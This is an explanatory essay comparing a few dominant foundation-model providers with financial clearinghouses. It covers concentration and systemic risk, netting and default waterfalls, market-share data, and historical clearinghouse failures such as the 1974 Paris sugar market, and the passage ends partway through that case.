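# Foundation models as central counterparties and the systemic risk of concentration

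## How a clearinghouse works, and why AI providers are compared with one

A central counterparty (CCP), or clearinghouse, is a firm that stands between the two sides of a financial trade. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and it guarantees that each trade will go through even if one of the original traders goes bankrupt. Clearinghouses handle futures, options and much of the trade in other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil, a share index or an interest rate. This protects traders from one another but concentrates a great deal of risk in one firm. If that firm fails, everyone who trades through it loses the guarantee at once. Economists call this systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads and disables a whole system.

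Writers on AI policy have begun to worry about a similar dependence on the few companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) looks to banking for lessons, as most later writers have done. The comparison with a clearinghouse is less common, but it is useful because financial regulators have spent decades working out what a firm in the middle of a market should hold in reserve and who should pay when the reserve runs out.

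### Novation, netting and margin

Suppose an airline agrees to buy 1,000 barrels of oil from a trading firm in six months at $70 a barrel. If the price climbs to $80, the contract is worth $10,000 to the airline. If the trading firm then goes bankrupt, the airline loses that $10,000. So each side has to judge whether the other will still be solvent in six months, and do the same for everyone else it trades with.

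Novation removes that worry by replacing the original contract with two new ones. The airline now has a contract to buy from the clearinghouse at $70, and the trading firm has a contract to sell to the clearinghouse at $70. If the trading firm fails, the clearinghouse must still honor its contract with the airline. As long as both sides pay, the clearinghouse has no stake in the price of oil, because whatever it loses on one contract it gains on the other, an arrangement bankers call a matched book.

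Netting means offsetting what a party owes against what others owe it, so that only the difference is at risk. Suppose firm A owes firm B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes A 80. The three debts total 270, and the failure of any one firm could leave another short. If all three debts go through a clearinghouse, A owes it 100 and is owed 80, so A pays 20, and B and C receive 10 each. Central clearing can also reduce netting. *Central Clearing Valuation Adjustment* (2015), a paper on the costs of cleared trading, lists the loss of netting across types of contract as a drawback. Two banks that trade both oil and interest-rate contracts with each other can offset one type against the other, but they lose that offset if only the oil contracts move to a clearinghouse.

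The clearinghouse collects two kinds of margin so that it can meet its guarantee. Variation margin settles past price movements, often daily, so that no large debt can build up. If oil rises from $70 to $72 in a day, the trading firm, which has promised to sell at $70, has lost $2,000. It pays that sum to the clearinghouse, which passes it on to the airline. Initial margin is a deposit that both sides make when they open the trade. The clearinghouse keeps it as collateral because, if a trader stops paying, prices may move before the clearinghouse can dispose of the trader's contracts.

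Most companies never deal directly with a clearinghouse. Only clearing members, usually banks and brokers, may do so, and they trade for themselves and for clients such as the airline. If a client fails, the member is responsible first. The clearinghouse takes on responsibility only when the member itself fails (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties*, 2021).

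### When a member fails

A member that misses a margin payment can leave the clearinghouse with an unmatched book. In the oil example, the clearinghouse must still supply the airline, but no one has to supply the clearinghouse, so it loses money whenever the price rises further. It therefore tries to end this exposure quickly by closing the failed member's contracts in the market or auctioning them to the other members. In a panicked market, bidders want compensation for taking on the contracts, and the clearinghouse loses whatever it pays them.

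Take a loss of 100. The clearinghouse covers it from several pots of money in a fixed order, the default waterfall.

| Money used | Who bears the cost | Amount | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed member's initial margin | Failed member | 60 | 40 |
| Failed member's share of the default fund | Failed member | 10 | 30 |
| Clearinghouse's own capital | Clearinghouse's owners | 5 | 25 |
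| Rest of the default fund | Surviving members | 20 | 5 |
| Further cash call | Surviving members | 5 | 0 |

The default fund in the table is money that all members pay in advance to cover losses beyond a failed member's own collateral. Under Cover-2, the stricter international standard, a clearinghouse's prefunded resources must be enough to cover the failure of the two members that would cause the largest losses. In the table's example, the failed member bears 70, the survivors 25 and the owners 5.

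The failed member's money is used first because that member took the risk. If others paid first, every member would have a reason to trade more recklessly. The clearinghouse's own 5, which the industry calls skin in the game, is used next, before the survivors' 20. At a loss of 100, the order of these two layers makes no difference because both are used up. At a loss of 74, the failed member's money covers 70 and the clearinghouse's owners lose the other 4. If the survivors' money were used before the clearinghouse's, the survivors would lose the 4 instead. The owners, whose managers decide how much margin to collect, would then lose nothing until the loss passed 90.

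The clearinghouse already holds every layer except the final cash call. That last 5 is a promise from the members, and the clearinghouse calls it in when they may be short of cash themselves. This is a form of wrong-way risk, the danger that a protection loses value in the same event that makes it necessary. A simpler case is a bank that posts its own shares as collateral. *Systemic Risks in CCP Networks* (2016) simulated the payments among clearinghouses and their members, with defaults and market swings reinforcing each other, and found that the need for ready cash was a bigger danger to members than credit losses. The simulations did not support the fear that clearing would spread contagion, but they did suggest that losses come when members can least absorb them.

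Surviving members do sometimes have to pay when another member defaults. In December 2013 a small Korean broker defaulted because of a trading error, and the other members paid more than $40 million to refill the default fund, according to *CCP failures* (2018), an article from the Bank for International Settlements. The article counts only three outright clearinghouse failures in the previous fifty years.

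If a cash call does not raise enough, the clearinghouse begins recovery, using measures in its own rules to keep operating. It can spread the remaining loss over its members or, as a last resort, tear up contracts at a price it sets. If that is not enough, it enters resolution, in which a public authority, usually the central bank, takes over and keeps the essential services running. The Reserve Bank of Australia warns that the authority may have to make decisions quickly and with incomplete information.

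If the airline's bank fails, the airline loses its only access to the clearinghouse through no fault of its own. Porting moves a client's contracts and margin from a failed member to a healthy one, so the airline keeps its protection against high oil prices.

A clearinghouse can also lose money, or stop working, for reasons other than a member's default, such as a cyberattack, a software fault, a legal order or a bad investment of the cash it holds. The resulting losses are called non-default losses. The waterfall is poorly suited to them because there is no failed member whose margin can be used first, and the default fund generally does not cover them. Much of the cost therefore tends to fall on the clearinghouse's own capital.

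### How few the AI providers are, and how many firms use them

A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve many different purposes once other people adapt it. ChatGPT is an application, and the GPT models underneath it are foundation models. The companies that train these models also sell access to them through an API, which lets another company's software send the model a request and get an answer back. A law firm's contract checker or a bank's customer-service line may run on a model that the firm or bank did not help build. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy report from Vanderbilt University, therefore treats the providers as platforms for other firms' products. It also recommends a neutrality rule, because the providers sell their own applications too.

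Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* names three of these providers as dominant, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best recent figures on their share come from *2026*, a November 2026 report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. Anthropic takes 55 percent of what companies spend on API access, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent, or 95 percent together. Total company spending to deploy AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, and the leading labs' share of it rose from 50 to 69 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about the ranking, but less so about how concentrated the market is. Spending figures also make the market look more concentrated than it is, because open models, which anyone can download and run, account for 4 percent of spending but 19 percent of usage.

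Card payments show a similar pattern. Ramp, an American company that handles other firms' spending, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that 56.8 percent of them paid for AI in October 2026. Anthropic had 44.8 percent of all the businesses in the sample as customers, OpenAI 40.6 percent and SpaceXAI 6.3 percent. The first two figures add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of the sample, about half of the firms that pay for AI, must pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those firms have a second supplier, but they may not be able to move their work to it quickly, since the second subscription may belong to a different department.

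Estimates of how many firms use AI vary with the sample. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey reported regular use somewhere in their organization, but Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that more than a third of them worked at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and estimated that 69 percent of firms used AI. Official American figures are much lower because they represent all businesses, most of them small. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17 to 20 percent for December 2025 to May 2026. By early October the share in the same survey was 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the data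 by the consultancy Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7 percent over recent surveys for firms with 250 or more employees.

For systemic risk, how heavily firms use AI matters more than how many use it. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Kharazian found that 1 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data supply 80 percent of the revenue to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A provider's failure would probably have little effect on the typical firm but could halt work at a small group of similar, heavy users. That could change as agents, programs that carry out multi-step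 tasks with little supervision, become more common. Agents now generate 80 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models in which Menlo Ventures has also invested.

Some scholars deny that this market is harmfully concentrated. Goldstein and a co-author (2026), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, because a model as good as today's best is cheap to train six months later. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also saw fierce competition among the leaders, though they feared that the market might tip later. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in a single year, so the market doesn't look like a settled cartel. But competition mainly affects prices and market power. Even if three companies compete hard for customers, a fault at any of them could reach a large part of the firms that have built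 on AI.

### The comparison and its gaps

Clearinghouses and a few AI model providers are both hubs that many parties rely on, and users of either cannot easily see how much others rely on the same hub. This similarity raises the question of whether those providers hold a place in the economy like that of a clearinghouse and, if so, which of a clearinghouse's safeguards they should have.

An AI provider is not literally a clearinghouse. It does not guarantee contracts. If two companies that use the same model trade with each other and one goes bankrupt, the other bears the loss and the provider owes it nothing. The provider does no netting either, because one customer's loss from a bad answer does not cancel another's gain. If many customers get the same bad answer, their losses add up. It also collects no collateral. Customers pay for what they use, and they do not pay into a shared fund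 to cover losses if the provider fails.

The main danger to a clearinghouse comes from its members, since its book balances until one of them stops paying. If an AI provider's customers went bankrupt, the provider would lose revenue, perhaps a lot of it if 1 percent of them supply most of the money, but the other customers would not be directly harmed. An outage, a flaw in the model or an order to withdraw it could hurt all the customers at once. In clearing, these are called non-default losses, and the waterfall does little to cover them.

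A clearinghouse must guarantee a cleared contract for as long as it stays open, which can be months. A request to a model is over when the answer arrives, so a customer can in principle send the next one to another provider. But its own software, tested instructions and staff habits tie it to the provider it already uses. Porting a client moves it between two members of the same clearinghouse, under the same rules, whereas changing AI providers can mean testing a product all over again. To make switching easier, Vipra and Korinek recommend interoperability standards modeled on Open Banking, the policy that made it easier to move between banks.

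Supervisors watch systemically important financial institutions, whose failure would endanger the wider system, more closely than ordinary banks. Vipra and Korinek suggest that regulators adapt this approach to the leading AI models, because an error in a model that runs much of an industry could bring the industry to a halt. Just as banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks, providers might have to invest in safety research in proportion to theirs, and they would have to publish basic facts about their models. Vipra and Korinek also list the provider's power to cut off a customer as a danger. However, they note that foundation models automate tasks and do not necessarily connect the two sides of a market. This counts against the comparison with a clearinghouse, whose job is to connect them.

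Others compare AI labs with banks. *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024), an opinion piece in West Hawaii Today, predicted that the public would have to rescue a failing AI lab as it had rescued banks. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposed formally designating labs whose failure or compromise would have wide effects as Systemically Important AI Institutions, with stricter requirements. The proposal copies the treatment of the largest banks. It begins with the systems that labs use internally, so it has little on customers who depend on a provider.

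Works that treat the provider as shared infrastructure come closer to the clearinghouse comparison. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that reliance on a few models could expose finance, healthcare and other critical sectors to a single fault, and noted that there was little research on predicting or preventing one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) likens the problem to banks' reliance on a few cloud-computing companies, where each bank's choice is reasonable but the choices together create a weakness that no bank can fix alone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) comes closest, listing a common foundation-model API alongside a settlement utility, a firm that completes trades by transferring the money and the assets. In its mathematical model, greater reliance on one shared supplier raises the minimum level of systemic risk,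 which institutions cannot diversify away. The model's numbers are illustrative, so the result shows how the mechanism could work but not how large the effect would be.

Writers on AI also use the word "clearinghouse" in other senses. In Mehta's proposal it is a government office that receives reports of dangerous findings and passes them on. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls for digital clearinghouses to secure transactions between AI agents and protect the people behind them from fraud. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) sets out a detailed design for such a body, which would use graded evidence to decide whether an agent had done what it promised, who was at fault and what payment should follow. This clearinghouse would be a neutral layer separate from the companies that supply the models.

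No published work appears to treat the model provider itself as the clearinghouse and work out what follows. Comparing providers with banks leads mainly to duties for the provider, such as capital, disclosure and supervision. Comparing them with clearinghouses also brings in the users, because a clearinghouse's users pay into a common fund before anything goes wrong and know in advance the order in which they would lose their money.

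## The 2009 decision to send derivatives through clearinghouses

Before 2008, banks arranged most derivatives directly with one another, often without a clearinghouse. These are called over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives because they are not traded on an exchange. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, its trading partners had to work out what it owed them and replace their positions in a panicked market. That same week, the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that had sold huge amounts of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay. AIG could not supply the collateral that its buyers demanded.

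Clearinghouses kept working after Lehman's default and soon moved its clients' positions to healthy members or closed them, according to Macrosynergy's *Central clearing and systemic risk*. A year later, in Pittsburgh, the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, agreed that all standardized OTC derivatives should go through central counterparties by the end of 2012. Banks would have to hold more capital against contracts that were not centrally cleared. Pirrong, an economist at the University of Houston, lists the beliefs behind the decision, including that clearing would reduce exposures through more netting and that clearinghouses would be strict about collateral.

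Governments took longer than planned to carry out the reform. As late as November 2022, only 18 of the 24 jurisdictions in the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, had their final capital rules for uncleared contracts in force, according to Markets Media's *FSB Reports on OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2022). The reform also did not suit its most famous case, AIG, because most of AIG's swaps were not standard and would never have gone through a clearinghouse, according to a Stanford GSB (2009) article on the research of Darrell Duffie, a professor at the business school. A clearinghouse can take only standard contracts, because it needs a reliable daily price to set margin and a ready market in which to sell a failed member's positions.

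### How much now passes through a few firms

*Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), published by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, puts the market's notional value at $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025. Notional value is the sum from which the parties calculate their payments, and it greatly overstates what anyone could lose. After netting, the amount at risk before collateral was $3.4 trillion.

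Interest-rate derivatives make up 79 percent of the market, and dealers reported 78.8 percent of them as contracts with a clearinghouse. That figure counts some trades twice, because when two dealers clear a trade, novation replaces their contract with two and each dealer reports its own. An uncleared contract between them is counted once. Correcting for this gives a minimum cleared share of 64.9 percent, up from 61.6 percent a year earlier. For credit default swaps, the reported share is 70.2 percent and the minimum is 54.0 percent. The G20 therefore largely achieved its goal in these two markets.

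The cleared business is much more concentrated than the dealing. LCH, a London clearinghouse that belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group, handles nearly all swaps in several major currencies through its SwapClear service. Clarus' *2025 CCP Volumes and Share in IRD*, from a market-data firm, gives these shares of the volume that clearinghouses handled in 2025:

| Swaps in | LCH SwapClear | Main rival |
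|---|---|---|
| Sterling | 99.99% | Eurex (Germany) and CME (United States), about 0.01% together |
| US dollars | 97.4% | CME, 2.6% |
| Euros | 95.2% | Eurex, 4.8% |
| Yen | 52% | Japan Securities Clearing Corporation, 48% |
| Chinese yuan | 31% | Shanghai Clearing House, 69% |
| Mexican pesos | 2.9% | CME, 95.7% |

In the last quarter of 2025, LCH also handled 99.1 percent of cleared volume in non-deliverable forwards, currency contracts settled without exchanging the currencies themselves, according to Clarus' *FX derivatives volumes at the end of Q4 2025*. But the EU's 2024 stress test of clearinghouses found no single dominant firm in shares or credit derivatives, as Jones reported for Reuters in *Clearing houses pass EU stress test that highlights LSEG, ICE dominance*.

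A clearinghouse's dominant position can change, but legal pressure changes it slowly. The EU has tried to reduce LCH's share of euro swaps, partly by requiring some firms to keep an active account at a clearinghouse inside the bloc. The rule took effect in June 2025, and LCH's share fell by 2.2 percentage points over the year. Clarus thinks the rule may well explain the drop. In yen swaps, where a strong local rival already existed, LCH's share rose from 32 to 52 percent in two years without any such rule.

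### When clearing makes exposures larger

Duffie and Zhu (2011) questioned the belief about netting while the G20 governments were still drafting their rules. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* showed that sending one class of derivatives through a clearinghouse can increase the average amount that traders stand to lose if a partner defaults.

Suppose a bank is owed 10 by a partner on interest-rate contracts and owes the same partner 10 on credit default swaps. The two debts cancel, so the bank loses nothing if the partner fails. If only the default swaps move to a clearinghouse, the bank owes 10 to the clearinghouse and is still owed 10 by its partner, so it loses 10 if the partner fails. But the bank can now offset its default swaps with all its partners against one another. It gains from the move only if this netting is worth more than the netting it gave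 up.

In the model, N traders each deal with all the others in K classes of contract. The classes are equal in size and independent, and gains and losses are equally likely. The unit of exposure is the average exposure to one partner in one class. Because random gains and losses partly cancel when added together, the exposure to one partner across K classes is √K rather than K. With four classes it is 2.

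Without a clearinghouse, a trader's average exposure to its N − 1 partners is therefore (N − 1)√K. If one class moves to a clearinghouse, K − 1 classes remain with the partners, for an exposure of (N − 1)√(K − 1). In the cleared class all N − 1 positions cancel against one another, which leaves √(N − 1). Clearing lowers the total only if

(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1) < (N − 1)√K,

and this simplifies to

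K < N² / (4(N − 1)).

For large N, the right-hand side is slightly more than a quarter of the number of traders. With four classes, N must be at least 15 for it to exceed 4, since it is 3.77 for 14 traders and 4.02 for 15.

| Traders | Average exposure, no clearing | One of four classes cleared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.00 | 8.93 | +11.6% |
| 10 | 18.00 | 18.59 | +3.3% |
| 14 | 26.00 | 26.12 | +0.5% |
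| 15 | 28.00 | 27.99 | −0.03% |
| 30 | 58.00 | 55.61 | −4.1% |
| 100 | 198.00 | 181.42 | −8.4% |

However many traders join, the saving from clearing one class of four stays below 13.4 percent. This limit assumes that the classes are equal. If almost all of a bank's exposure lies in one class, moving that class loses little netting with the others, so the case for clearing interest-rate swaps was stronger than the case for clearing a smaller class alone. The formula also leaves out collateral, and the G20 was counting on stricter collateral as well as netting. But the formula still shows that clearing doesn't reduce exposure automatically. The netting that a clearinghouse disrupts is also large. In ISDA's data, offsetting contracts between the same parties removed 85.3 percent of the market value at risk at the end of 2025.

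The same arithmetic favors one clearinghouse over several. Suppose 15 traders clear two classes of derivatives. In a single clearinghouse, positions in the two classes offset each other, and each trader's exposure to it is √28, or 5.3. With two separate clearinghouses, the exposure is 3.7 to each, or 7.5 in total. Duffie and Zhu proved that separate clearinghouses for different classes always produce larger exposures than one for all of them. Splitting also means that banks need more cash on hand. A bank that owes 50 at one clearinghouse and is owed 50 at another must pay the first 50 before it receives the second. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (2026) works through an example and cites earlier research in which compression, or cancelling contracts that offset one another, overcame this effect.

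A bank with a large position may also have a reason to split it among clearinghouses on purpose. Each clearinghouse sees only its own part and charges margin as if that part were all that would be sold in a crisis, though the other clearinghouses would be selling the same contracts at the same time. *Systemic Risks in CCP Networks* credits this point to Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan (2014).

Later work mostly changed the assumption that everyone trades with everyone. Real derivatives markets have a few big dealers and many small traders with one or two partners each. A firm with only one partner in a class has nothing to offset there, so clearing that class can only reduce its netting. Garratt and Zimmerman worked out the general case in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?* When a small number of dealers trade many classes, clearing one of them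 raises both the average exposure and its variance, a measure of how widely exposures swing. In large networks where a few dealers hold most of the links, clearing one class always worsens average netting, according to FindKnowDo's summary, *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central Clearing*. Garratt and Zimmerman also found cases where the average rises but the variance falls. A regulator who mainly fears extreme losses might accept the higher average in those cases.

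### The same banks everywhere

Netting is a reason to have few clearinghouses, but it doesn't address what happens if one of their largest members fails, and the members are largely the same banks. The fullest data come from BIS's *Analysis of Central Clearing Interdependencies* (2018), a study by five international committees of regulators that covered 26 clearinghouses in 15 jurisdictions as of October 2017. The two largest clearinghouses held nearly 40 percent of all the margin and default-fund money, up from 32 percent a year earlier. Of the 306 clearing members, the 11 largest were each linked to 16 to 25 of the clearinghouses. If one of those 11 defaulted at one clearinghouse, it or its affiliates could default at up to 24 others.

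These banks also supply services that clearinghouses need to survive a default. Of the 101 firms that gave clearinghouses credit lines or other emergency funding, 82 were also clearing members. So were 29 of the 56 custodians, the firms that hold the clearinghouses' cash and securities. One member supplied six kinds of service. If a large member defaulted, a clearinghouse could therefore also lose a lender and quick access to some of its collateral. The credit line would carry wrong-way risk, because it could fail when the clearinghouse needed it.

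The regulators acknowledged limits to their figures. They counted connections and did not measure net exposures, so a bank with links to 25 clearinghouses might owe very little at most of them. But each clearinghouse listed only its 25 largest members per service, so the count probably misses some overlap among smaller members. The data are also nine years old, but clearinghouses still share many members, according to the February 2026 member lists that *Deepening the Secondary Market* used to map the densest part of the network.

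Veraart (2023) argues in *CCPs United* that stress tests should take these shared members into account, because a few large banks account for most clearing. The Cover-2 standard applies to each clearinghouse separately and does not account for what the surviving members are paying elsewhere. *Systemic risk in markets with multiple central counterparties* traces how one clearinghouse's rescue measures can hurt another. A clearinghouse in trouble may hold back part of the variation margin it owes to members whose contracts have gained value. A member counting on that money may then be unable to pay a second clearinghouse, even though the second one has no failed member of its own.

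The main evidence on the other side comes from the simulations in *Systemic Risks in CCP Networks*. The paper attributes the lack of contagion to the large banks that dominate membership, which are diversified and whose possible losses through clearinghouses are small next to their capital. Its four authors worked for Bank of America, which has an interest in the answer, but the explanation is plausible for ordinary crises. It is weaker for a crisis that has already used up the banks' capital, when several of them would be likely to fail together.

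Clearing also has a weakness unrelated to defaults. Kenyon and Green (2018), in *Will Central Counterparties become the New Rating Agencies?*, compare clearinghouses with the rating agencies that gave high grades to bad mortgage securities before 2008. The agencies were few, hard to replace and built into regulation, and a wrong rating cost them little directly. Kenyon and Green point out that none went bankrupt over its ratings. Clearinghouses set the prices that their members must accept for margin, and a poor pricing method has little direct effect on the clearinghouses because their books are matched. Kenyon and Green feared that users would stop checking the prices, and they advised regulators not to give any source of prices a privileged status.

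### What concentration buys AI users

This worry applies to AI more directly than anything about netting does, because an AI provider also supplies many firms with answers that they may stop checking, and it seldom bears the loss when one is wrong. But no government told firms to send their work to three AI companies. Korinek and Vipra argue that the cost of making a model pushes the market toward concentration.

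A provider pays a large fixed cost to train a model, then much less to adapt it to a particular task or answer a request. If training costs $1 billion, that is $1,000 per customer with a million customers and $10 with 100 million. This is an economy of scale. The provider also gains an economy of scope, because the same model can edit a letter, plan a trip and find errors in computer code, so the provider can spread the cost over many industries.

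Outsiders can only estimate the fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra cite a figure of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. An earlier version of their paper cited $630 million for the whole project, with about three quarters of it for computing. Both figures came from the research group Epoch AI, but the second implies a computing cost more than three times the first. The trend is clearer, as spending on computing for the leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. As the fixed cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. But the market was growing too, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would grow faster. They also expected a lab with better models to use them to build the next ones sooner, which would extend its lead.

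A clearinghouse gets a benefit from size that AI providers lack. In Duffie and Zhu's formula, each new trader gives the others more positions to offset, so existing members gain directly. Korinek and Vipra find little of this in AI, because a ChatGPT user gets no significant direct benefit when someone else signs up. Users benefit mostly indirectly, through lower prices and better models, and to a small degree through the data that users generate.

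Safety work should show the same economies of scale, although no published study appears to have measured them. Searching a model for dangerous behavior costs about the same whether ten firms use it or ten million. If a provider with a million business customers spends $200 million a year on testing and security, each customer pays $200 for protection that none could afford alone. A thousand small developers would have to repeat much of that work or skip it. Concentration makes such spending affordable but doesn't ensure that it happens, and competition may even reduce it. Korinek and Vipra describe prices in 2024 that barely covered the cost of running the models, which left little to pay for anything else. Customers can leave over visible mistakes, but they have no reason to pay extra for protection against rare disasters because they can't easily judge how good it is.

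Central control also makes repairs fast. If a provider finds that its model gives dangerous advice about a drug, it can change the model or filter its answers once, and every customer who uses the hosted model gets the correction with the next request. With an open model that thousands of firms have downloaded, each firm has to install the fix itself, and some never will. Clearinghouses make central changes too. According to Kenyon and Green, LCH changed how it valued its dollar, euro and sterling swaps on June 29, 2010, and its members had to accept the new prices from that day. But a mistaken change reaches customers just as quickly as a correction, and they cannot test it first.

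The case against concentration is that customers' losses from a shared error add up, with no gains elsewhere to offset them. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million to a model's error. If they use separate models that fail independently, together they lose an average of $1 million a year, and the chance that ten or more are hit in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all move to one provider whose better testing halves the risk but whose errors affect every firm, the average loss falls to $500,000 a year, but about once in 200 years all 100 firms lose at once, for $100 million. This is the reverse of Garratt and Zimmerman's middle case, where clearing raised the average exposure and reduced the swings. Each firm has good reason to choose the safer provider, which halves its own risk. The cost falls on whoever has to cope when 100 firms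 fail together, such as their insurers, their customers or the government.

The example compares two extremes. Real models may share some errors even when different companies build them, which would weaken the case for using several. A single provider's faults may also reach only some of its customers. The benefit of diversity depends on how often different models fail together.

Duffie and Zhu's strongest argument for a single clearinghouse, that separate ones break up netting, does not apply to AI because its users have no positions to net. Splitting the work among several AI providers does lose some economies of scale, because each provider pays for its own training and testing. Besides common standards, Korinek and Vipra suggest services that offer several models for one fee.

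A second provider helps only if it does not fail with the first, and AI providers are linked much as clearinghouses are linked by the members they share. In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, was Anthropic's competitor, investor and preferred cloud provider, much as one bank can be a clearinghouse's member, lender and custodian. Amazon had also invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia made nearly all the specialized chips in data centers. Rival AI firms have since begun sharing computing power, so a customer who pays two providers may still depend on a single data center.

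## Clearinghouses that delayed or rewrote losses: Paris 1974, Kuala Lumpur 1984, London 2022

A clearinghouse's managers decide when a member has defaulted and, in an emergency, may help set the price at which everyone's contracts settle. Both decisions move losses from one group of traders to another. The managers are neutral only while the book is matched, because a large member's default gives the clearinghouse a stake in the price. The managers acted too late in Paris in 1974 and Kuala Lumpur in 1984. The London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of trades within hours in 2022.

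### One broker in the Paris sugar market

*The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) reconstructs the Paris case from French government and commercial archives. The clearinghouse that failed, the Caisse de Liquidation des Affaires en Marchandises (CLAM), was the only one on the Paris Commodity Exchange. It was a listed company with 35 brokers as members.

Between November 1973 and November 1974, fears of a worldwide shortage drove the price of sugar from 1,300 to 8,100 francs a ton. Trading in Paris grew from 54,000 tons a month at the end of 1971 to 1.9 million tons a month three years later. Most sellers were sugar producers and dealers. Many buyers were private individuals, and 97 percent of the individuals with a net position were betting on a higher price.

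CLAM relied almost entirely on margin. The archives show that it raised initial margin from 140 francs a ton to 800 during the boom, which kept it at about 10 percent of the price, while London's clearinghouse asked for 2 percent. This contradicts a 2010 International Monetary Fund account, reprinted in Kiff's *History of Central Counterparty Failures and Near-Failures*, that blames CLAM for not raising margin as prices became more volatile.

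The exchange also limited daily price moves to roughly the same 10 percent, so one day's fall could not exceed the margin. But this protected CLAM only if it could sell a failed member's contracts at the limit price. When traders expect the price to fall again tomorrow, no one buys at today's limit, and a large position cannot be sold.

One broker, Nataf, built up such a position. It held 9 percent of CLAM's open positions in January 1974, 20 percent in April and 56 percent when it defaulted, all on behalf of about 600 private clients. CLAM could charge a large member extra margin but never did. It had no default fund, so any loss beyond a member's own margin fell on CLAM's capital, which the stock market valued at 31.8 million francs. By late November Nataf's position was about 100,000 tons and the daily price limit was 300 francs a ton, so a single day's fall could cost 30 million francs,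 nearly all of CLAM's market value.

### A week of silence

The price of sugar peaked on November 21 and fell by 21 percent by December 2, hitting the daily limit seven times. More than nine in ten of Nataf's clients had bought in October or November, near the peak. Some did not know that a broker could ask them for more money. Others stopped paying once they had ordered a sale, even though the broker could not find a buyer. On November 25 Nataf's account at CLAM fell 2 million francs into deficit.

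At that point CLAM had some reason for calm. It held 74 million francs of initial margin from Nataf, and a strike had slowed the mail and telephone services that brokers used to collect money. Bignon and Vuillemey accept that a delay of a day or two was normal. But the shortfall then grew almost every day, and CLAM still did not report a default to the brokers' association. It also kept registering Nataf's trades, against its own rules, and nearly half of those orders were to buy more sugar. On November 27 the price did not hit the limit, so CLAM could have sold part of the position or hedged some of it in London and New York. It declared the default on December 2, after the shortfall had used up all of Nataf's initial margin.

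The delay gave Nataf time to find another 21 million francs in cash and bank guarantees and to reduce its position by about 6 percent. But Bignon and Vuillemey argue that CLAM could have made the same sales itself, without the new purchases.

They also found that Nataf favored its weakest clients. In the five trading days from November 22, clients with more to lose bought at lower prices. Brokers registered their trades with CLAM only at the end of the day, which gave them time to decide who got which price. The pattern was weaker for sales, and the sample is small, with 314 trades for 67 investors. But it fits the idea that any firm with a matched book will start to help the customers who might bankrupt it, at the expense of those who can still pay.

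### The fight over the settlement price

CLAM now held a position it could not sell. Another fall to the limit would have brought down two more brokers, and a longer slide as many as ten. On December 3 the Minister of Commerce closed the market at the urging of CLAM and the brokers' association. Under Article 22 of the market's rulebook, if war or another case of *force majeure* stopped trading, all contracts would settle at the average price of the previous 20 trading days. That average was about 7,400 francs a ton, while the last market price was 6,217.

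Nataf would not have defaulted at 7,400. The difference on its position alone was worth about 120 million francs, almost four times CLAM's market value, and the sellers would have had to pay it.

| Settlement price (francs per ton) | Where the price came from | CLAM's loss |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,400 | Article 22 average | None |
| 6,217 | Last market price, and the first rescue offer | 8.1 million francs |
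| About 5,900 | Point at which CLAM's capital runs out | 31.8 million francs |
| 5,700 | Later rescue offer | More than its capital |

Marcel Varsano, who ran a large sugar-dealing firm, offered on the sellers' behalf to take over Nataf's position at 6,217 francs. CLAM would have lost about a quarter of its value, and the market could have reopened quickly. The offer was generous, because 6,217 was a limit price and the true market price was lower. CLAM refused. As sugar kept falling, the sellers reduced their offer to 5,700 francs and kept it open even after the market had dropped far below that, but CLAM never accepted.

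It was waiting for the courts. On December 11 the Paris Commercial Court upheld the use of Article 22. CLAM immediately demanded margin from the sellers on that basis, but they refused to pay. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in February 1975, and in June the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, annulled the minister's decision to close the market. Two days later the government dismissed CLAM's board. Sugar was then at about 1,450 francs.

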